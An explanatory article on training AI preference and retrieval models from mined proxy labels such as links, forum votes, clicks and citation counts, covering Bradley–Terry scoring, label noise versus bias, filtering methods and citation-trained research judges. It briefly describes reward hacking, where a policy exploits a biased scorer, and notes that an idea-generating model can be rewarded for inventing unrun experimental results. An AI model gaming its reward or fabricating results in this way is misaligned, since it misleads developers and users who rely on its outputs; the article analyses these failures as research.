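# Training AI preference models on mined labels: links, votes, clicks and reactions in place of human judgments

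## Preference models, proxy labels and two kinds of error

A preference model, also called a reward model, takes an output, such as an answer to a question, and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer it to the alternatives. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a score. They then train it on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. Paid workers usually supply the labels, but labels can also come from traces that people left for their own reasons, such as a link, an upvote, a click or a heart under a chatbot's reply. These labels are cheap and plentiful, but many are wrong. The harm from wrong labels depends more on whether the errors are random or systematic than on how many there are.

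The scores have three main uses. A search engine can order documents by them, and a model used this way is called a ranking model. A chatbot developer can have the chatbot write several candidate answers and show the user only the one that scores highest, which is called best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are the training signal. The policy, meaning the AI model in training, produces answers, and an algorithm shifts it towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying far from where it started. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the preference model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards. In RLHF, though, developers have to learn the scoring rule from data, so a mistake in the data becomes part of the goal.

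### From comparisons to scores

The standard bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. Give each output a score r. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability of preference, p. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

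Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most likely. For a pair with a chosen output w and a rejected output l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the chosen output 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two equally the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, 2.13. The pull on the scores is also strongest in that last case, which is what one wants when the label is right and the opposite of what one wants when it is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Search engineers have the same formula under another name: *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that it is widespread in learning-to-rank, often with no mention of Bradley and Terry. Lessons about labels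 for search therefore carry over to chatbots more directly than one might expect.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four conditions the model assumes: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between the numbers matters, and pairs are independent, with no effects from particular annotators. Real preferences often violate these. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask where the randomness in the labels comes from. On their reading, each output has a fixed true value, and each judge adds a personal bias to it and picks the output with the higher total. If the difference between a judge's biases for the two outputs follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. That distribution is centred on zero, so individual judges may lean either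 way as long as their leanings cancel across the population, and much of the trouble with mined labels starts when they don't.

Preference models for answers also have sparse training data. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. A typical answer, by contrast, appears in only one comparison, so a preference model can score it only by its features, that is, by its likeness to other answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and some regularity conditions, a neural network trained this way converges on the true values, up to an arbitrary constant.

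### Why look beyond paid judgments

Collecting enough human comparisons is expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers discard much of the early material while both sides work out what the instructions mean. Supply is also limited. Lambert describes vendors who are short of qualified people and favour large customers, with work in mathematics and coding booked weeks ahead. Comparisons are most useful when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new model calls for new comparisons. Companies release little of the data they buy.

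Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a well-known public set of human comparisons, holds about 169,000 pairs, while *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew about 15 million from votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. At a dollar each, that many human comparisons would cost about $15 million. Labels from another AI model are the obvious alternative, at less than a cent each by Lambert's estimate, but they have their own problems.

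Developers want a judgment such as "this answer is more helpful", which a vote does not record. That judgment is the target, and the proxy label is what they take from the trace and use in its place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the recorded proxy. Its cases come from decision-support tools, such as a hospital's model that may predict the cost of care because nobody has recorded medical need. Earlier research had traced racial disparities in access to health resources to a similarly poor choice of label. Weak supervision is the general practice of training on labels that are inexpensive, plentiful and known to be partly wrong. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) applies it to preference models with rules as simple as "prefer the longer answer".

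Several kinds of proxy can stand in for human judgments of preference. A link from one web page to another suggests that the second is worth reading on some subject, and a citation suggests the same about a scientific paper. The layout of a web page also shows which title belongs to which text. Forum votes rank the answers to a question. Clicks, skips and time spent on a page record what users did without anyone asking their opinion, while emoji reactions are deliberate but brief. Written rules, such as those about length or forbidden words, can be applied without any data from users.

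### Random noise

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p, and accidents flip a share e of the labels whatever A and B contain: a slip of the finger, say, or a bug in the script that collected the data. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the preference was for A and the label survived, with probability p(1 − e), or it was for B and the label flipped, with probability (1 − p)e. Together that makes

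observed p = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.74. The log-odds gap between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A is still ahead. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model. Every pair keeps its order as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels are random, and above it the order reverses.

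More data reduces the uncertainty about the 0.74. It does not reduce the share of wrong labels, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) points out. Telling 0.74 from an even split takes about six times as many labels as telling 0.90 from it, at the same level of confidence. For pairs close to a tie, the factor is 1 / (1 − 2e)², or 2.8. A developer can therefore compensate for the noise by collecting more labels, and mined labels often cost little.

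The flip rate also doesn't have to be the same for every pair. Sun and colleagues assume that judges err more often when two answers are close in value, and require only that judges do better than chance and improve as the gap widens. In one worked example with normally distributed values, judges get 67.5% of pairs right, rising to 84.3% when the variance of the values is ten times as large.

Random label flips preserve the order of the outputs better than the sizes of the gaps between their scores. Suppose a third output, C, loses to B as badly as B loses to A. Without noise, the gap between A and C is 4.39, the sum of the two smaller gaps of 2.20, allowing for rounding. With a fifth of the labels flipped, A beats C in 79% of labels, which gives a gap of 1.34, but the two smaller gaps add up to 2.09. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, because random flips shrink large gaps proportionally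 more than small ones. This doesn't matter for best-of-N, since the top answer stays on top, and Sun and colleagues argue that such uses need only the correct order, a property they call order consistency. In reinforcement learning, the size of a gap can determine how far the policy moves, so the shrinkage is a real but modest problem there.

Random noise is well understood, but the account above assumes unlimited data, and noise causes more trouble in practice. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put noise in preference data at 20–40%, counting ambiguous pairs as well as wrong ones. They also cite a finding that a 10% rise in the noise rate can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. A large network that sees each pair only once or twice has room to memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones, and, as the loss figures above show, a label that contradicts the model's prediction has the most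 influence on training. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) addresses the problem by assuming a known flip rate, which in practice it tunes by cross-validation.

### Systematic bias

Now suppose A is better than B by 1.0, so that people judging on quality would choose A 73% of the time. B has some feature that raises its proxy score by 1.5, such as greater length, more humour or a famous name. The personal biases in the earlier derivation no longer centre on zero, because the feature shifts everyone's choices in the same direction. The gap in the labels is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so B is preferred with probability σ(0.5), about 62%.

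Collecting more labels makes this worse. A majority vote on the pair has roughly a one-in-ten chance of favoring A with 25 labels, and less than a one-in-a-hundred chance with 101. The convergence proof of Sun and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that the model will find the values behind the labels, which here are quality plus 1.5 for the feature. A policy trained against such a model gains more by adding the feature than by improving the answer by a full point. It can therefore engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

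Developers usually test a preference model by holding back some pairs from training and measuring how often the model predicts their labels. This test doesn't reveal bias in proxy labels, because the held-back labels have the same bias. If the labels favor B 62% of the time when A is the better answer, a model that gives B a 62% chance is perfectly calibrated to the labels but wrong about which answer is better. Only labels from outside the proxy can expose the error, so developers keep a gold set, a small sample of pairs that people have judged carefully.

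The accuracy of a set of labels doesn't show whether its errors are random or systematic. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged mostly by graduate students, Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred about 70% of the time. Always labeling the longer answer as better would therefore be wrong about 30% of the time, the same error rate as flipping a random 30% of the judges' own labels. A model trained on enough of the randomly corrupted labels can learn what the judges valued and agree with them far more than 70% of the time, whereas a model trained on the length-based labels learns to prefer longer answers and still agrees with the judges only about 70% of the time.

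An error is systematic for a given model if something in the input predicts it. Suppose early answers on a forum collect extra votes. If nothing in their text reveals when they were posted, the model can't learn to favor early answers, and the errors behave like noise. But text tends to contain hints (early answers may be shorter because they were hurried, for example), and a large model is good at picking them up.

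Human judgments also contain both kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and that AI-written labels are the reverse. But Lambert also warns in the same book of paid annotators who favour long answers, flattery and strong opening lines, so "low" must mean lower than in AI-written labels. Mined labels vary in both noise and bias, and a single source can be high in both.

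### What to ask of a proxy

Bias can't be detected from the labels alone, so finding it requires examining how they were produced, starting with who produced them. Stack Exchange votes come from the site's users, whose idea of a good answer may differ from that of a teenager asking a chatbot for advice. Paid labels raise the same doubt. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists as an open question whether judgments made at work transfer to the people who will use the product.

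A label also depends on what the person saw when giving it. A user who clicks a search result is choosing among the results on the screen by title and snippet, so the click can't be a judgment of the page, which the user hasn't opened yet. In a lecture, Lambert describes five interfaces for collecting preferences, from a research tool that shows the full conversation to a thumbs-up button, and observes that each affects the preference it captures. A button with no option for a tie will record a preference even when the user has none.

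People also act for reasons other than quality, and naming those reasons lets a developer test for them. Authors cite papers out of courtesy, voters reward jokes, and a user may send a heart because the chatbot was kind, with no view on whether it was right.

The hardest information to recover is who stayed silent. Guerdan and colleagues list selective labels and selection bias among the ways a proxy can differ from its target. In both, the data record outcomes for only some cases, and those cases were not selected at random. Each item has a propensity, which is its probability of being seen or drawing any reaction regardless of its quality, and for most items on most sites it is small. If only delighted users press the heart, a missing heart can mean boredom, mild satisfaction or anger, and a pair that ranks "heart" above "no heart" puts all three on the losing side.

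## Labels from links and page structure

A person who adds a link to a web page writes a few clickable words, called the anchor text, and chooses the page they lead to. The words often resemble a search query. *Selective Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "kansas city zoo", which leads to a Yahoo page about the zoo. A developer can treat such anchor text as a pseudo-query, a stand-in for a real search, and the linked page as its relevant result. Some other page serves as the negative, the result that should rank lower, and the two pages form a preference pair for that query.

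The person who made the link chose the linked page, but they almost certainly never compared it with the page the developer later picked as the negative example. The label can therefore be wrong because the link is a poor recommendation or because the negative example is just as good.

Even a sincere link is evidence of relevance more than of quality. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval Training with Web Anchors* (Xie, Liu and Xiong, 2023) includes a training pair whose pseudo-query is "How COVID19 Vaccine Can Destroy Your Immune System" and whose positive document is an article about consent forms in vaccine trials. The two are on the same subject, so the label is passable for training a search engine, but it would be a bad guide to which of two answers is more accurate.

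The usual training loss compares the linked page d⁺ with several negatives d₁, d₂, … at once:

loss = −log [ e^s(q, d⁺) / ( e^s(q, d⁺) + Σ e^s(q, dⱼ) ) ],

where s(q, d) is the model's score for page d given query q. With a single negative, the fraction in brackets equals σ(s(q, d⁺) − s(q, d⁻)), which is the Bradley–Terry probability again. With more negatives, it is the probability of picking the linked page out of the whole line-up. Most of the models in this section are embedding models. They turn the query and the page separately into lists of numbers and use the similarity of the two lists as the score.

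### Headlines as queries

Page structure also supplies pairs. A headline can stand in for a query and its article for the relevant document. Section titles and the passages under them can be used the same way, as can questions and their answers. *An Approach for Weakly-Supervised Deep Information Retrieval* (MacAvaney, Hui and Yates, 2017) paired headlines with articles, drawing on 1.8 million articles from the New York Times. Restricting the headlines to 6–16 words left 133,000 of them. This approach later became known as content-based weak supervision.

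A random article is too easy a negative example for a headline. A sports report may share no words with "Nixon Resigns", so a model learns little from rejecting it. Some headlines are also nothing like queries, such as "When Bird Flies In", the headline of a story about the basketball player Larry Bird.

The first remedy was to search the collection with each headline, using BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. (Other researchers have used its scores directly as labels.) If the headline's own article was not in the top 30 results, MacAvaney and colleagues discarded the pair. Otherwise they kept it and used the top six other articles as negatives. A second filter compared the pattern of word matches in each pair with the patterns in 64,000 pairs of real queries and documents, and kept the 100 headline-article pairs closest to each real pair.

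A neural ranking model called PACRR scored 22.2, 28.6 and 31.4 on three years of a public search test after training on headlines with the first filter, and 19.7, 25.3 and 30.9 after training on about 19,000 human judgments. These scores are nDCG on a scale of 0 to 100, which gives relevant documents more credit the higher they rank and divides the total by the best possible total. However, the human judgments covered only 50 queries, and the models that matched single words rather than phrases did worse on headlines than on human labels.

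The second filter raised PACRR's scores to 24.3, 31.2 and 36.2. This gain deserves less weight because it was not statistically significant and the 64,000 example pairs came from the test queries. MacAvaney and colleagues left out the relevance labels, but the filter still selected training data that resembled the test.

### Learning which links to keep

Anchor text is messier than headlines. Many links are functional, such as "homepage" and "contact us", and others are too vague to identify a page, such as "customer support". Zhang and colleagues asked four graduate students to judge 100 randomly chosen anchors, and more than nine in ten seemed reasonable as searches. But when the students compared the linked page with one that BM25 had retrieved for the same words, they found the linked page more relevant only about half the time.

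This result is no better than chance. With a hundred anchors, the margin of error is roughly ten points, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to use raw links as preferences. The approach is still workable if links are chosen selectively, because some are much more reliable than others. A link reading "homepage" is almost useless, while one with a specific description may be very good.

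ReInfoSelect, by Zhang and colleagues, learns by trial and error which pairs of anchor text and linked page to train on. A selector network takes as input the anchor text, the page and the word matches between them, then keeps or discards the pair. The ranking model trains on the pairs kept from each batch. ReInfoSelect then measures the model's nDCG on a set of queries with human relevance judgments, and uses the change since the previous batch as the selector's reward. Reinforcement learning makes the selector more likely to repeat choices that preceded an improvement.

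With a small ranking model, the selector kept 91% of the judged pairs early in training and 56% later. An almost random model can learn something from nearly any pair, but as it improves, it gains only from good ones.

On a test collection of 200 queries, a ranking model built on the language model BERT scored 30.0 without any mined labels, 30.7 with about 100,000 unselected anchors and 32.6 with anchors selected by ReInfoSelect. Training on five million pairs from clicks on the Bing search engine gave 33.3. For the smaller model, unselected anchors lowered the score from 28.7 to 28.4, while selection raised it to 30.9. Free public links thus came close to a private click log, at least on this collection. ReInfoSelect still needs human judgments, both to reward the selector for its choice of training data and for the final tuning.

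Xie and colleagues used a simpler procedure on a larger set of links. They started with 117 million anchors and removed links within a single website, links in headers and footers, and links with common functional words, which left 20.7 million. They then trained a small classifier to tell 300 real search queries from random anchors and kept the quarter of anchors that looked most like queries. Capping the number of links per page left 4.25 million. In a comparison on 400,000 pairs, the classifier improved the average score by only 0.6 points over the rules alone. The full model beat other embedding models trained without human labels, but it averaged 38.8 across 19 test sets, below the 41.3 of BM25, which needs no training.

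The order of training also matters. In *Building Retrieval Systems for the ClueWeb22-B Corpus* (2024), models whose final training stage used anchor text ranked documents worse than the first-stage search whose results they were supposed to improve. Further training on MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries with human relevance labels, recovered most of the lost quality. Mined links seem safer to use before training on human labels than as the final stage.

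### E5 and the consistency filter

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, gathered pairs from across the web to train a family of embedding models called E5. Simple rules removed the worst material, such as very long Reddit comments, and left about 1.3 billion pairs. A consistency filter then cut these to about 270 million. All but 6 million of the survivors came from six sources:

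| Source | Used as the query | Used as the relevant passage | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Title or abstract | Abstract, or a cited paper's title or abstract | 90 million |
| Common Crawl, a public web archive | Page title | Passage from the page | 69 million |
| Reddit | Post | Upvoted comment | 60 million |
| Wikipedia | Article name and section title | Passage from the section | 24 million |
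| Stack Exchange | Question | Upvoted answer | 19 million |
| News sites | Headline or highlight | Passage from the article | 3 million |

The filter works in three steps:

1. Train a model on all 1.3 billion noisy pairs.
2. For each pair, use that model to rank the pair's own passage against one million random passages for the same query.
3. Keep the pair only if its own passage comes first or second.

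Wang and colleagues justify this filter by noting that neural networks trained on noisy data tend to fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. A model that hasn't trained for too long can therefore be used to find many of the errors in its own training set. The filter removes almost all random mismatches. An unrelated passage would reach the top two about twice in a million tries, so if all 1.3 billion pairs had been random, only about 2,600 would have survived.

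Filtering the pairs also improved the model's scores. Across six test sets, a model trained on a million unfiltered pairs averaged 34.9, while one trained on a million filtered pairs averaged 40.7. With all the data, the scores were 50.0 without the filter and 51.6 with it, even though the unfiltered set was about four times as large. The smaller advantage is consistent with many of the discarded errors being random, since more data also reduces the effect of random errors. The mid-sized E5 model averaged 42.9 on BEIR, a collection of public retrieval tests, against 41.7 for BM25. According to Wang and colleagues, it was the first model to beat BM25 there without labelled training data.

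Later developers kept the idea but disagreed on the details. In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) filtered 470 million pairs down to about 235 million. They also tried keeping every pair whose similarity exceeded a fixed threshold, but found that this discarded good pairs with low similarity and led to worse retrieval. This is to be expected because some queries have low similarity to every passage, including the right answer. A threshold penalises those queries, whereas a ranking compares passages only for the same query.

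*Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (Nussbaum and Duderstadt, 2025) describes the multilingual successor, which applies the top-two rule separately in each language, to segments of a million pairs. This left 1.6 billion pairs. The filter for Arctic Embed 2.0, another multilingual model, accepts the top 20 out of three million, making it more than three times as lenient relative to pool size. Nobody seems to have a principled way to set the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues chose theirs by looking at samples.

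### What the filter misses

A consistency filter removes pairs that disagree with what a model has already learned. If the model learned an error from the data, pairs with the same error pass. Suppose an advertiser pays a thousand websites to link the words "best mattress" to one shop's page. The filter tests whether a query and a passage belong together, so it would keep these pairs because the page is about mattresses and the pairs are consistent with one another.

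Search engines had this problem first. Once they counted links as recommendations, people had a reason to manufacture them by buying links, posting them in comment sections or building link farms, which are networks of sites made to link to one another. In 2003, as a prank, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to the official biography of George W. Bush until it became Google's top result for them. A developer mining anchor text at the time would have collected each link as a separate vote for the biography, and a model trained on enough of these links would learn the association that the filter is supposed to catch.

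An early defence, TrustRank, ignores the text and looks at who is linking. Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed it in 2004 on the assumption that good pages seldom link to spam. People first check a small set of seed sites by hand. Trust then spreads outwards from the seeds along links:

t = α M t + (1 − α) d.

Here t is the list of trust scores, M divides each page's trust equally among the pages it links to, and d places all the starting trust on the seeds. The constant α, commonly 0.85, makes trust fade with distance from the seeds. A link farm of a million pages that all link to one another has no trust unless a trusted page links to one of them. For mined labels, this suggests discarding links from untrusted pages before filtering by text. The method can underrate good new sites, which few trusted pages link to yet, and it can pass trust through comment sections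 on respectable sites, where anyone can post a link. Since 2005 site owners have been able to mark such links "nofollow" to show that they don't vouch for them, and a developer can leave those out.

Popularity distorts the labels even when every link is honest. People link to pages they have come across, and they come across popular pages more often, so how many links a page gains depends on its visibility as well as its quality. A page with 10,000 inbound links is preferred in at least 10,000 pairs, while an equally good page with one link may be preferred in only one. Xie and colleagues used at most five inbound links per page, which reduces that ratio to five to one, but a page with no inbound links is still never preferred. If the linked pages share a visible trait, such as professional design copy or a well-known brand name, the model can learn to prefer that trait.

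The filter also makes the opposite mistake of discarding correct pairs. An answer that shares few words with its question may be what a model needs to learn from, but a weak filter model will rank it low. Nussbaum and colleagues found that a filter model with 22 million parameters, which an earlier team had used, regularly discarded such pairs, so they replaced it with one of 109 million. The larger model presumably helped, but they don't report how many correct pairs were still lost. Correct answers to common questions can also be lost, because a million random passages may include two or three that answer the question as well as the original does and push it out of the top two.

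### Good pages used as negatives

The losing side of a preference pair can also be wrong, because developers usually assume that any page without a label is irrelevant. A relevant page used as the losing page is called a false negative. It reverses the pair, so training teaches the model to rank a good page lower.

The easiest way to get negatives is to use the passages from other pairs in the same training batch. E5 used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each query had more than 32,000 negatives, few of which would have been relevant by accident. A model learns finer distinctions from hard negatives, which resemble the query, but these are also much more likely to be good answers because developers take them from the top results of a search.

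Datasets labeled by humans also contain false negatives, which are relevant passages treated as irrelevant. For MS MARCO, assessors looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, and every passage they didn't see became a potential negative. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to find relevant passages among the hard negatives, and the stronger GPT-4o to recheck those passages. They counted at least one false negative in 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO training examples, which is 67%, although they give the share as 56% in the text. In some other datasets, the share was around 3–6%.

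They then compared several repairs, using an E5 model and 16 test sets from BEIR. The original data gave an average score of 50.8. Deleting every affected example lowered it to 50.6, while deleting only the false negatives raised it to 51.1. Relabelling the false negatives as positives worked best, at 51.5. On the seven test sets furthest from the training data, relabelling raised the average from 42.5 to 44.5.

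The relabelling also contains errors. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and human judges was 0.39 on 670 pairs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine* for a question asking which of two other magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food. The better retrieval scores suggest that the relabelling corrected more labels than it made wrong.

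A precaution that takes less computation is to reject any negative that scores too close to the positive. Nussbaum and Duderstadt accept a negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's, so if the positive scores 0.80, they reject any negative scoring 0.76 or higher. Thakur and colleagues object that such a rule assumes false negatives always score that high, but whether they do varies from one query to the next. The rule also removes difficult negatives that really are wrong.

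*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses openly available language models to repair mislabelled negatives. The model first copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or marks the passage as having no answer. It then ranks these snippets by how directly they answer the query. *ARHN* relabels a negative as an additional positive if it ranks above the original positive. It removes negatives that rank lower but still contain a possible answer, and keeps only passages with no answer as negatives. On the BEIR benchmark, combining relabelling and removal worked better than either one alone.

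But this procedure assumes that the original positive is correct. The instructions require the language model to rank any snippet that gives a different answer below the positive's snippet, even if that answer is correct. Thakur and colleagues found a question about the founding of the world's premier ice hockey league where a passage marked as relevant gave 1997, the year a single team began. The right date, 1917, was in a passage marked as a negative. If the first passage were the positive, Choi and colleagues' rule would remove the correct passage and keep the wrong one. Thakur and colleagues also leave the positives unchanged, reasoning that people chose them after reading the query. Nobody chose mined links that way, so a developer who corrects only the negatives leaves errors in the positives, the less trustworthy half of the label.

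## Labels from citations

Citations link papers to one another, and databases count them. A developer can therefore compare two papers by their citation counts, instead of comparing a linked page with an arbitrary one. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citation counts to train Scientific Judge, a preference model for research ideas. They then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. They call the procedure reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) because the researchers who cite papers replace paid annotators.

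Tong and colleagues define an idea's potential impact as the expected number of citations it will receive over all future years. By that definition, a citation count differs from the target only because it covers a limited period. A developer who wants a model to recognise good research also needs citations to reflect merit, which is much less certain.

### From papers to pairs

The papers come from arXiv, a site where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields post their work. Tong and colleagues found citation counts for 2.3 million papers and kept the 2.1 million posted by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same arXiv subcategory, such as quantum physics or computer vision, that had appeared at about the same time. The paper with more citations became the preferred one. Each pair had to meet two conditions:

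c₁ − c₂ ≥ 8 and (c₁ − c₂) / c₁ ≥ 0.3,

where c₁ is the higher count. Papers with 10 and 2 citations can form a pair. Papers with 100 and 75 can't, because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. The conditions remove near-ties, which luck could easily decide, but they also mean that a paper with fewer than eight citations can appear only on the losing side.

This procedure produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics and about 10% from computer science. The "taste" they reflect is therefore largely that of physicists.

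Without matching, many labels would reflect age and field. A paper from 2010 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2024, and papers in a large field collect them faster than papers in a small one. As a rough model, suppose that

log(citations) = q + f + a + b,

where q is the paper's merit, f the effect of its field, a the effect of its age, and b everything else, such as fame and fashion. For two papers of the same field and age, f and a cancel, which leaves

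(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B).

*Science of science* (2022) makes the same argument with a causal diagram. If field and year affect citations but not quality, adjusting for them makes citations a better indicator of quality. But the b terms remain, and even f cancels only roughly because subfields differ. For example, one published test pair compares a 2015 paper on rotating molecules with a 2015 paper on quantum algorithms, a subject that grew enormously over the next decade.

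### Training the judge

Scientific Judge doesn't give each paper a score. It is a language model that reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out some reasoning, and answers A or B. Tong and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. For each pair the model writes eight answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it names the more-cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then turns each reward r into an advantage:

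advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight answers are the same, the pair has no effect on training.

Wrong labels have a disproportionate effect here, as they do in the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the model picks the better paper in seven of eight answers, but the label wrongly marks the other as better. The one answer that matches the label gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct answers get −0.38 each.

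### Right in both orders

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Tong and colleagues therefore showed the model each test pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the model named the more-cited paper both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores about 25%, and one that always answers "A" scores zero.

On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.3% to 61.9%. Guessing would score far above 5.3%, so the untrained model must have contradicted itself or given no usable answer on most pairs, and much of its gain came from learning to answer consistently.

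If a model gets a share s of the pairs right in both orders, its accuracy in a single order lies between s and (1 + s) / 2, because at best it gets every remaining pair right in one of the two orders. By the published scores, the smallest model's single-order accuracy was at most 53% before training and at least 62% after, so it did get better at picking the more-cited paper. For the 30B model, the range is 70–85% before and 83–91% after. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone can't show how much of its 13-point gain comes from better judgement and how much from consistency.

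The test pairs are also easier than the training pairs. In each test pair, the more-cited paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, without any of this training, scored 81.6% on the same pairs, effectively tying with the 30B judge. It did better in computer science and worse in physics and mathematics.

### Newer papers, other fields and other measures

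A language model may know how well an older paper did because it has read about it. In one published example, the judge prefers the paper introducing Open3D, a software library for 3D data, and its reasoning includes the claim that the library has over 10,000 citations. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) proposes using models' memory of papers to measure research impact, since exposure affects both what a model remembers and what researchers cite. Newer papers are a fairer test. The table shows the share of pairs that the 30B model got right in both orders.

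| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores for online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

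The papers from the last four months of 2025 appeared after the base model came out, so they can't have been in its training data. Training helped about as much on these papers as on older ones, which means memory of the papers themselves can't explain the improvement.

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained another judge only on computer science. Its score in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the judge trained on all fields. In mathematics it reached 83.3%, compared with 89.7%. About a third of the gain in each field carried over from computer science. Some of that gain may come from greater consistency, which would help in any field. The result for biology is weaker still, because the gain there is only nine pairs.

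The ICLR scores come from reviewers who read the submissions, so they are the best evidence that the judge has learned something about merit. But the test is easy, because Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers, after removing those on which reviewers were unsure or disagreed. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and one pair matched a theoretical paper rated 10 with a rejected paper rated 0. The judge can tell excellent submissions from terrible ones, but this test doesn't show how well it would compare two respectable ones.

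Altmetric scores reflect mentions in the news, on social media and in policy documents, so a judge that had learned only to predict which papers get attention would also pass this test.

### Training a model to propose ideas

Scientific Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. For each of 4,000 such seed papers, it writes eight ideas, which then play a round-robin tournament. Every idea meets every other, making 28 comparisons, and a 4B version of Scientific Judge predicts which of the two would get more citations if both appeared at the same time. The reward for idea i is its win rate,

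rᵢ = (number of wins) / 7,

so an idea with five wins gets 0.71. GRPO then makes the winning ideas more likely, as before.

The tournament needs no absolute score, but it measures ideas only against one another. Each comparison has exactly one winner, so the eight rewards average 0.5 however good or bad the ideas are, and a flaw that all eight ideas share does not lower their rewards.

Tong and colleagues then compared the trained 30B Thinker with the model it started from, using 200 seed papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea would have more impact, and the trained model won 81.5% of the time. A second Thinker, trained with an ordinary 4B model as the judge, won 73.0%. Equally good models would each win 50%, so training without citation labels produced 23 of the 31.5 points gained. The labels added the other 8.5 points, which is only just outside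 the margin of error for 200 seeds. On seed papers from later in the year, the win rates were 83.0% and 70.5%, which is stronger evidence that the labels helped.

All of these results depend on the verdicts of language models, which answered the same question about citations as the judge that supplied the rewards. Tong and colleagues checked the panel on real papers, where its majority vote matched the citation labels 84.4% of the time. Unlike most real abstracts, Thinker's describe results of experiments that nobody has run. In one, a proposed system called MetaAgent "outperforms fixed-tool baselines". Training can therefore reward a model for inventing impressive results. One reason Gemini 3 Pro gave for preferring another idea was that it was "better-branded".

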